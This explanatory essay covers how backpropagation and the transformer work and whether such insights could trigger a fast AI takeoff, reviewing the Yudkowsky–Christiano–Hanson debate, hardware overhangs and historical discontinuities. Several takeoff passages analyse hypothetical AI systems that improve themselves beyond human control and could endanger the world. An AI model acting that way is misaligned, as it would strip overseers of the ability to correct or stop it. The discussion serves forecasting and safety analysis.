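# Past AI breakthroughs, fast takeoff and the trend in software progress

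## Backpropagation, the transformer and the question they raise

Backpropagation and the transformer are two of the ideas behind today's leading AI systems. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought backpropagation to wide notice as a method for training neural networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design. Both often come up in arguments about how abruptly AI might improve. Some people expect a single new idea to take AI from modest ability to far beyond the human level within months, and the field's biggest past ideas are the obvious place to look for a precedent.

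### Neural networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a strength, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes on a single number, usually after a small further step such as replacing a negative total with zero. Nearly everything the network can do depends on the values of its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 independent experts, gives the example of image processing, in which the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge during training without a programmer specifying them.

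Training is the search for good weights. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This stage, which developers call pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers.

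Loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. To get it, take the probability that the model gave to the correct token and compute the negative of its natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and complete certainty in the right token gives zero. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss on that text, and lower is better. (Many papers report "perplexity" instead, which is the same information on another scale: a perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

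Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that other researchers had fitted to transformers two years earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the added error from having too small a network, which shrinks as N rises, and from having too little data, which shrinks as D rises. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from real models.

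A bigger network and more data both require more arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text, so a model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that they used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train the larger of their two original transformers, which took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the safety report. That is more than four million times the compute used for the larger original transformer.

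### What backpropagation computes

Training a network requires working out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss. One brute-force method is to change a single weight slightly, run the network again, note whether the loss rose or fell, then restore the weight and move on to the next. This would take a billion runs for each small update to a network with a billion weights.

Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on every weight, using one forward run and one backward sweep. The forward run produces the output and records what every unit did. The backward sweep starts at the output, where the error can be measured directly, and works towards the input. At each layer, it uses the chain rule from school calculus to calculate how much the units there contributed to the error in the layer after it. The result is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would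 change if each weight were changed slightly on its own.

Backpropagation can be shown in a network with only two weights. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 3 and the second weight is 2, so the middle unit has the value 3 and the output is 6. If the right answer was 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1. Working backwards, the loss changes at a rate of 2 per unit of output. Its rate is 2 × 3 = 6 for the second weight and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for the first. The factor of 2 from the output appears in both, and backpropagation takes little compute because it calculates such shared factors once and reuses them. Reducing each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives weights of 2.96 and 1.94, an output of about 5.74 and a loss of about 0.55. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

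The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The 6 in the compute formula is the sum of roughly two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Rumelhart and colleagues presented backpropagation, which others had partly anticipated, and stressed its effect on a network's "hidden" units. These units belong to neither the input nor the desired output, so the training data doesn't directly specify their values. Backpropagation nonetheless leads them to represent useful features of the task, which set it apart from earlier, simpler learning rules. It works for many network designs, and developers also use it to train transformers.

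### From LSTMs to the transformer

For years, the standard way to handle the order of words in a text was the recurrent neural network. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. At each step it computes a new state from the previous state and the current token. Plain recurrent networks learn poorly from long texts because backpropagation has to pass the error signal back through every step, multiplying it each time, and the signal has often shrunk to almost nothing by the time it reaches the early tokens.

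The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases this problem. It adds a memory cell and gates, which are learned controls over what the cell keeps, takes in and passes on. The network can then retain information over much longer stretches. When Vaswani and colleagues wrote their paper, LSTMs and similar networks were the state of the art in translation and language modelling.

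Even with gates, an LSTM layer still has to process a text one token at a time. It can't compute the state at position 500 until it has the state at position 499, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Graphics chips are fast because they do many operations at once, and a long chain of dependent steps wastes much of that capacity. Developers can use the spare capacity by running several texts side by side, but with long texts they soon run out of memory.

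A transformer does away with the chain. In its place it uses attention, an operation that compares all the positions in a text with one another. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The network turns these scores into proportions that add up to one, and the token's new representation is the average of all the values in those proportions. In symbols:

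Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values for the whole text, stacked into tables. Softmax turns scores into proportions. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each key, keeps the scores from growing so large that the gradients nearly vanish. The network learns how to produce the queries, keys and values during training. Vaswani and colleagues show a sentence in which several of these comparisons link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase.

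Each layer of the original base model ran eight such comparisons in parallel, then put each position separately through a small ordinary network. Translation systems already used attention before 2017, nearly always together with a recurrent network. The transformer was new because it used attention without the recurrence.

Attention on its own ignores word order, so the designers had to add a signal for position to each token. The number of comparisons between tokens also grows with the square of the text's length. By the paper's formulas, ignoring constant factors, an attention layer does about twice as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer on a 1,000-token text in a network that uses 512 numbers per token. But the recurrent layer must do its arithmetic in 1,000 successive steps, while the number of successive steps in the attention layer stays the same however long the text is. Attention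 also connects any two tokens in one step, whereas in a recurrent layer information from the first token has to pass through every token in between to reach the last.

The gain is large in training because the complete text is already available, so a transformer can predict the next token at every position at once, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each position. When it generates new text, it still has to produce one token at a time. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models are now transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

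### Takeoff and why its speed matters

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure its speed by the time between the first near-human-level AI and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, while a slow one might take years or decades.

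Cotton-Barratt and Ord give several reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers today do not know what form advanced AI will eventually take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to see the actual systems and direct their work accordingly. Concern would also spread through society, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Competitors would have time to catch up, making it less likely that the outcome depends on one system and its flaws.

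They advise people who can influence the speed of takeoff to generally push for a slow one. But they think technical safety research should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, because so little other work would get done in that case that each extra piece would be more valuable.

Scott Alexander draws a similar contrast in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account on his blog Astral Codex Ten of a long dispute between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In a slow takeoff, people can test how systems slightly below the human level behave and bring governments in, though the process will be crowded and hard for anyone to steer. In a fast takeoff, the methods for keeping AI under control have to be ready beforehand, because there will be no chance to learn by trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may control what follows.

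Christiano expects weaker but still useful versions of a technology to arrive before the powerful one, so he leans towards gradual change. Yudkowsky points to inventions that worked because someone found a missing ingredient. His example is the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than a larger version of one that had failed. Another of Alexander's posts, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, describes the AI equivalent, in which a single key insight might turn "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". Fast takeoff has other possible causes, such as AI systems taking over AI research, but people look back at backpropagation and the transformer because of the single-insight possibility.

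### Two questions

Here, an insight is any new idea, large or small, about how to build or train AI systems. A triggering insight is one that would start a fast takeoff by itself. People often confuse two questions about these insights.

The question is whether backpropagation or the transformer was the kind of insight that could trigger a fast takeoff. Neither did so when it appeared, but AI was then far below human level, so the useful question is what a similar idea would do if it arrived much later.

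The research group Epoch AI uses "software progress" to mean the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, thanks to better algorithms or data. One of its examples is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Researchers measure these savings over the years, and forecasters extend the trend into the future. The question is whether the trend already includes insights as large as one would have to be to trigger a fast takeoff. If it does, a forecast that extends the trend already accounts for the next breakthrough, without specifying what it will be.

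In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines what progress in language models has consisted of. He wants to know how fast takeoff might be if a different approach to AI one day replaces language models.

An estimate by Ho and colleagues shows that a single idea can be a large advance and still fit the trend. They put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7.2, meaning that the older designs would need 7.2 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. Extrapolating their trend, they also estimate that all the improvements in pre-training between 2014 and 2023 were together worth a factor of about 22,000. Because such gains multiply, we compare them by their logarithms, and log 7.2 divided by log 22,000 is about one fifth. The transformer was therefore worth about a fifth of nine years' progress,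 or a little under two years. The estimate is loose, with a 95% interval for the gain of 3.3 to 45.7, equivalent to between one year and three and a half years of progress. Even at the top of that range, a design that displaced its rivals almost everywhere was worth only a few years of progress at the average rate.

Those numbers are all compatible with either answer to the trigger question, because a saving in compute at a fixed loss doesn't show what the same saving would do to a system already close to the human level. A firm "no" to the trigger question would not answer the trend question either, since the trend line may well include ideas as big as the transformer and still leave out a bigger one.

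## What an insight must do to trigger a fast takeoff

People who call an idea a breakthrough may mean any of five things, each of which can happen without the others. It may be a large insight, which greatly improves what a given amount of compute can do. It may cause a discontinuity, which is a jump in a measured trend, sized by how many years of earlier progress it equals. It may carry a technology over a threshold of usefulness, so that people can do something nobody could do before. It may release a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that the new idea can use at once. Or it may start a self-reinforcing process, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

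### Five properties that come apart

Solar panels work on a different principle from burning fuel, but they caused no sudden drop in the price of electricity because for decades they were much worse than existing sources. Paul Christiano thinks this is the usual course for a new technology, and gives digital computers, early cars and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as other examples. In a large field, people notice a new technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so a graph of the two shows fairly smooth curves that cross. A steady trend may also contain many new ideas. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-shaped curves, with a new technique taking over each time the last one reaches its limits.

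AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an example of a jump without a large insight. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky agree that little in it was new. Christiano attributes the jump mainly to a large laboratory taking on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He also doubts that it was far above the longer trend.

The Wright brothers' Flyer crossed a threshold in 1903, but air travel took many more years and a lot of investment to matter to the economy. A threshold can also lie on a smooth trend. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

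Image recognition offers a small example of an overhang. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin after its designers trained it on two graphics cards of a kind already sold for video games. The result drew money and people into the field, but AlexNet could not help design its successor.

A self-reinforcing process can start without a new idea at that moment, as it did in the first nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago piled up uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one further neutron.

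### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades, with no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own work would take it to superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, but his argument about innovation doesn't depend on that.

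The argument is about how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much progress comes in a few big steps. Hanson holds that most progress comes from many small improvements, and he sees no reason for AI to be an exception. Part of his evidence is that citations are concentrated in a few papers to about the same degree in every academic field, including computer science. But citations only roughly measure how much an idea improves a technology, and a pattern of many small steps and a few large ones still allows for an occasional very large one.

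Yudkowsky made his case at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He had come to think that historical analogies contradict one another too much to settle anything, and that it would be better to ask what an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve intelligence. In one passage, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he disputes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that Moore's law would keep its pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the minds designing the chips ran a million times as fast as human ones. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If transistor density doubles every 18 months with human engineers, dividing by a million gives 47 seconds. The real figure would be far longer, since factories and experiments don't speed up along with thought. But the old trend came from engineers working at human speed, so there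 is no reason to expect it to hold once they are replaced.

This argument is about feedback, and many small improvements could produce the fast minds just as well as one great insight. Yudkowsky relies more on human evolution to argue that one change can make a huge difference. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. The second step was also quick, taking seven million years. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year.

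Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so an easy improvement in that ability could go unused for a long time. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but few companies would make that mistake. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they would quickly adopt any simple change that made those systems ten times better.

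That is a good reason not to expect the jump to repeat, but it applies only to changes developers know about. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution shows what is possible, since some fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up a vast range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. If a similar change is possible in AI and nobody has thought of it, competition gives developers a reason to look for it but doesn't ensure that they find it early.

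### Christiano's test

Christiano set out the gradualist case in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect, so the world should already be changing very fast before the most powerful systems exist. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

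Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would feel fast to anyone living through it. World output now grows by just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, whereas doubling in four years requires annual growth of 19%. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which defines the terms quite differently, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition, a probability of about 30%.

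AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for exceptions to Christiano's pattern, which are times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only ones it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, but growth since 3000 BC, including during the Industrial Revolution, has sped up gradually enough to count as slow under this test.

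The test measures economic output, but AI could improve steadily for years while making up too little of the economy to show up in the total. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. In that case, AI would have a major effect on output only when it was about to transform everything, so gradual progress in the technology would look abrupt in the economic figures.

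A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of when that would happen. In the model, AI can do all the work that people do, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, then total output is 2 when AI output is also 1, and a year later it is 1 + 3 = 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI output reaches 1, it is only 1/81, so total output is about 1. Output therefore almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling starts, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that earlier doubling.

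Suppose AI output grows fivefold each year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is a third of human output, because the total then grows from 1⅓ to 2⅔ times human output. The economy has grown by only about half in the four years before that, even including ordinary human growth of 3% a year. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, although AI output followed a smooth exponential curve. In this model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year.

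Another reason Yudkowsky distrusts the test is that regulators can hold back useful products for years. He thinks AI might therefore destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. A world could fail Christiano's test because its regulators were slow or because many small improvements added up to fast growth, so failure would not show that a single insight had set off the takeoff.

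### How an overhang could turn an idea into a takeoff

A hardware overhang builds up when the supply of computing power outgrows what known methods can use. Suppose the best method stops improving at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while existing data centres could supply 10²⁸ FLOP within a few months. The 1,000-fold surplus is of little use until someone finds a method that keeps improving with more compute. They can then use the surplus without waiting for new chips, and afterwards run many copies of the finished system on the same chips.

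Yudkowsky described something like this in 2021. He suggested that once someone had put together the pieces of a general intelligence, they could build one 100 times as large by adding 100 times as many chips, and that it might run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. That would be more brainpower than had gone into designing it.

Christiano doubts that developers will have so much room to expand. They can easily spend 100 times more when that means a million dollars, less easily when it means 100 million, and at 10 billion they will do so only for the most important tasks. He expects companies to have done most of the scaling up they can afford by the time AI approaches the human level. But he accepts that an overhang could lead to a fast takeoff in some circumstances. In his example, researchers are working with 10³⁰ FLOP, their existing methods stop improving with more compute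 at around 10²⁵, and a new method is more than ten times as efficient.

High spending on hardware doesn't rule out a fast takeoff and may make one worse. It limits how much more a company can buy, but a far more efficient method would run on all the hardware that companies had already bought for the old one. The disagreement is then about whether the old methods still use that hardware well when the new idea arrives.

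### Whether any takeoff would look continuous afterwards

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds* and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Yudkowsky's view that the arrival of human-level AI would be a phase change.

Yudkowsky argued that, whatever happens, somebody will be able to find earlier systems that led up to it. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at 20% of the speed of their later one. So a precursor, or a smooth curve running through the event, doesn't show that people at the time had useful warning.

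Yudkowsky made the same point about self-improvement. Christiano had written that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" could mean an hour before, and that in a chain reaction a multiplication factor of 0.999 is very different from one of 1.001. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 5,000 generations about 7 remain with a factor of 0.999, while there are about 148,000 with a factor of 1.001.

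But at a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That happens quickly if a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but takes a very long time if each one lasts as long as a training run. So growth continues once the threshold is crossed, but its speed depends heavily on the length of each round. Astral Codex Ten also questions the comparison, because a reactor constantly loses neutrons, whereas an AI keeps the improvements it has made. Any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore "critical" in a sense, however slowly it improves.

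The weak form of the claim about hindsight is hard to dispute, because people can find a smooth curve behind almost any event. For the same reason, it doesn't favor a fast takeoff over a slow one. The stronger claim is that the last systems before the threshold will have little effect on the world. Christiano predicts the opposite, because if some system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have got there first. Much of the evidence on this disagreement would come only at the very end.

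Yudkowsky named three developments that would fit Christiano's view much better than his own: a single training run costing $10 trillion, salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary good programmers, and world economic growth of 10% a year that clearly came from AI. His own view didn't rule any of these out, he added, so they could make it less credible without refuting it. Christiano's list was easier to check in the short term. He would be surprised if a clever idea in a well-funded area helped more than quadrupling spending on compute, and more surprised if the idea allowed an algorithm to scale when it hadn't before. He conceded that the large gains reported for the transformer counted somewhat against him.

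One of the events they discussed has since happened. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-readable mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Yudkowsky called the result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

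In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had treated it as weaker evidence than that. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and said that it wouldn't surprise him much. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 40% if the end was about five years off and 65% if it was further away. He also warned that existing techniques might solve the problem while AI was still a long way from general intelligence. The proof has now come while world growth is still far below 7%. Their forecasts covered slightly different questions, but if we treat them as comparable, the proof should shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. It is also weak evidence about sudden insights, since a run of ordinary improvements could have produced the same proof. As Williams points out, the ability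 behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

### How often past technologies jumped

Christiano's case rests partly on the claim that technologies rarely jump when many people are trying hard to improve them. The same group that examined the history of world output also carried out the most systematic check of this claim, in a study led by Katja Grace, who summarised it in 2020. The researchers took a measure of a technology, such as the span of the longest bridge, and worked out how fast it had been improving. They then calculated how many years the old trend would have taken to produce each jump. If record spans had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the expected record by 500 metres, that would be a discontinuity of 100 years.

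They examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one trend equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They also found several dozen smaller or less certain jumps. The ten events include the first nuclear weapons, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and a new high-temperature superconductor.

Very large jumps do happen, but ten in 37 is not a reliable estimate of how many technologies have one. Some of the trends run for centuries, and a single event can show up on several of them. The researchers also chose many of their cases because somebody already suspected a jump, which probably makes jumps look more common than they are. The causes vary too. The *Great Eastern* was mainly a much bigger ship, built by people willing to pay for one, while nuclear weapons depended on new physics.

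A jump on one measure may be far smaller on another. The atomic bomb released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it was less of an advance in the ability to destroy cities, because fleets of ordinary bombers had already burned down much of urban Japan.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2021 discussions, asked what bridges have to do with AI. Whether an undiscovered algorithm can do science as well as a person on modest hardware is a fact about computation, he argued, and we can't learn it from the history of steamships. Carl Shulman, another participant, answered that the record shows what the space of ideas is usually like. When thousands or millions of people contribute, the many small advances tend to average out, and this has been true in computer science too. He expects progress to speed up greatly once AI is helping with AI research, but supposing that a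 record-breaking algorithm will also turn up at that moment adds a second unlikely event to the first.

Shulman's argument is a good reason to start with a low probability for a triggering insight, but not a negligible one. Nuclear weapons are on the list, and physicists had specific reasons to expect a jump before anyone had built a bomb. Similarly specific evidence about AI would outweigh the base rate. The base rate also applies best to ideas in the areas where most researchers work. Yudkowsky expects the decisive idea to come from a neglected area of the field, as the Wright Flyer did when most of the money in transport was going elsewhere.

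### Four tests for a triggering insight

An insight could start a fast takeoff by itself in two ways. It could be so powerful, and have so much hardware ready to run it, that it took AI most of the way from human level to far beyond human level at once. Or it could be more modest but start AI rapidly improving itself. Four tests help to tell whether a past or future insight is either kind.

1. Size of the gain. The useful measure is the number of years of ordinary progress that the insight replaces. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, roughly threefold a year, a tenfold saving in compute is worth about two years and a thousandfold saving about six. Whether six years is enough depends on how far AI still has to go.

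2. Speed of arrival. An idea may be worth a factor of 1,000 in the end but only a factor of two in its first version, with the rest coming from years of refinement by many groups. Competitors and governments then have time to react. What counts for a fast takeoff is the gain available within the first few months.

3. Threshold or overhang. An insight is more dangerous if it makes possible something that the older methods couldn't do with any affordable amount of compute, or if a lot of hardware is standing by that the older methods couldn't use well. How much unused hardware there was at the time is something one can estimate for past cases.

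4. Feedback. The improved system has to speed up the search for further improvements, and each round has to be short. Astral Codex Ten imagines a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating the next AI, followed by systems that do 2%, 5%, 50% and finally all of it. Christiano describes a similar sequence in which AI research doubles its speed after 12 months, again after 6 and again after 3. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 24 months however many doublings there were. Such a process could run on small improvements alone, so finding that AI research is speeding up doesn't by itself point to a triggering insight.

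## Whether backpropagation was such an insight

Among past ideas in AI, backpropagation is perhaps the best candidate for an insight large enough to trigger a fast takeoff. Nobody has found another way to train large neural networks that works nearly as well for the same compute. But it had very little effect for decades after its discovery, mainly because the computers, data and supporting techniques of the time were inadequate.

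### How the backward sweep saves work

In the earlier two-weight example, each weight affected the output along a single path. Units in real networks usually feed several others, so a weight can affect the output along many paths, and the chain rule adds up the effects. A network with five weights is enough to show this.

Let the input be 1. Unit A multiplies it by 2, so its value is 2. Units B and C both take A's value, with weights of 1 and 3, so B is 2 and C is 6. The output is 2 × B + 1 × C = 10. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 1. The backward sweep then goes as follows:

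1. Output: the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (10 − 9) = 2 per unit of output.
2. Weights into the output: multiply that 2 by the value each weight acts on. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the weight on B and 2 × 6 = 12 for the weight on C.
3. Units B and C: multiply the same 2 by the weights themselves, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for B and 2 × 1 = 2 for C.
4. Weights from A: multiply these by A's value, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 for the weight into B and 2 × 2 = 4 for the weight into C.
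5. Unit A: it affects the loss through both B and C, so add the two paths, which gives 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10.
6. First weight: multiply by the input, which gives 10 × 1 = 10.

Changing the first weight directly confirms this. Raising it from 2 to 2.01 raises the output to 10.05 and the loss to about 1.10, so the loss rises by roughly ten times as much as the weight.

The addition in step 5 matters more as networks get deeper. A network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each has 10²⁰ paths from one input to one output. Backpropagation doesn't need to list them, because the total for each unit already includes every path from that unit to the output.

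Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. Early researchers mostly used units that jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, as they believed real neurons did. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the backward sweep would multiply by zero and the network would learn nothing.

### How large the gain was

The brute-force method of nudging one weight at a time takes n + 1 forward runs for n weights, including one run with every weight unchanged. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three forward runs, however many weights there are. It therefore reduces the computation by a factor of about (n + 1)/3, which is 2 for the five-weight network, 333,000 for a million weights and 333 million for a billion.

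Mathematicians call the general method behind backpropagation the reverse mode of differentiation. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), Griewank quotes a 1982 article by the optimization expert Phil Wolfe, who called it a "common misconception" that computing the gradient of a function of n variables must take n + 1 times as much work as computing the function itself. Wolfe put the usual ratio at only 1.5. Counting only multiplications, Griewank derives a ratio of exactly 3 for a broad class of functions. In *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (2015), the AI researcher Chris Olah estimates that backpropagation can make training a modern network ten million times faster, so that it takes a week instead of 200,000 years. Backpropagation needs more memory, however, because the computer has to keep the results of the forward run for the backward sweep, or else store some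 of them and recompute the rest.

These figures overstate backpropagation's advantage because hardly anyone would have trained a network by adjusting one weight at a time. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once built a learning machine that estimated one derivative per cycle, but it worked so badly that he never published it. A fairer baseline is the best alternative people were using to train hidden units.

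The Boltzmann machine, which Terrence Sejnowski and Geoffrey Hinton developed in the early 1980s, is a network whose units switch on and off at random. It learns by comparing how often pairs of units are on together when it is given data and when it runs freely. Both measurements are noisy and the difference between them is noisier still, which makes learning very slow. *Backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws on interviews with the researchers, quotes Sejnowski as finding backpropagation "about an order of magnitude faster", and more accurate if he let it run longer.

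A tenfold gain equals about two years of recent progress, while a 333,000-fold gain would equal almost twelve. Sejnowski's figure is one person's recollection of experiments on small networks, and the advantage may well be greater on large ones. But at the time, people could only run small networks. His own NETtalk, which learned to read English text aloud, was large for the 1980s with 18,629 weights. Even the comparison that favors backpropagation gives only about a 6,200-fold gain at that size. Backpropagation's advantage is scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute, and most of it lay at network sizes that no computer of the time could handle.

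### A method discovered several times

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, worked out the method in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors build up over a long calculation. By Griewank's account, the idea came to Linnainmaa on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He did not promote it as an efficient way to calculate gradients, and he published some of the results in English only in 1976. The work drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

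Paul Werbos developed backpropagation separately at Harvard. In his doctoral thesis, *Beyond Regression* (1974), he called it "dynamic feedback" and proposed it as a way to fit complicated statistical models with little computation. The thesis was largely about forecasting nationalism and political change, but neural networks had been part of his plan from the start. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988), Werbos recalls that he circulated a version for neural networks in 1971 and 1972, when much of the scientific community considered such work neither interesting nor acceptable. He therefore generalised the method to suit conventional forecasting.

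David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982, and at first his colleagues were not impressed either. Hinton told him that it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, even though much better settings exist. Hinton went back to Boltzmann machines and spent more than a year trying to make them work well before he returned to backpropagation. None of the students in his group wanted to program it, so he did it himself over a weekend.

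The experiments that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986 were tiny. In one, a network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to tell whether a pattern was symmetrical after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns. In another, a network learned facts such as "Colin has an aunt Jennifer" from two family trees, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered the other four correctly. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input contained none of these. Rumelhart and colleagues also reported that local minima rarely caused trouble, and that adding a few more connections usually removed the problem.

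People still argue about who deserves credit for backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of the LSTM, objected when Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, and Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply that he had never claimed to have invented it. The repeated discoveries are a kind of natural experiment for the trigger question, because people found the same idea in 1970, in the early 1970s and in 1982, and each time it had little immediate effect on AI.

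### Why the large effect came in 2012

The first practical successes were in reading handwriting. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network, which needs far fewer weights because it applies the same small set at every position in an image. The network had about 9,760 weights, trained for three days on 7,291 images of digits, and misread 5% of the test images. According to the website A History of AI, postal services and banks later used similar systems to sort mail and read cheques. Backpropagation had become useful, though only for a narrow task.

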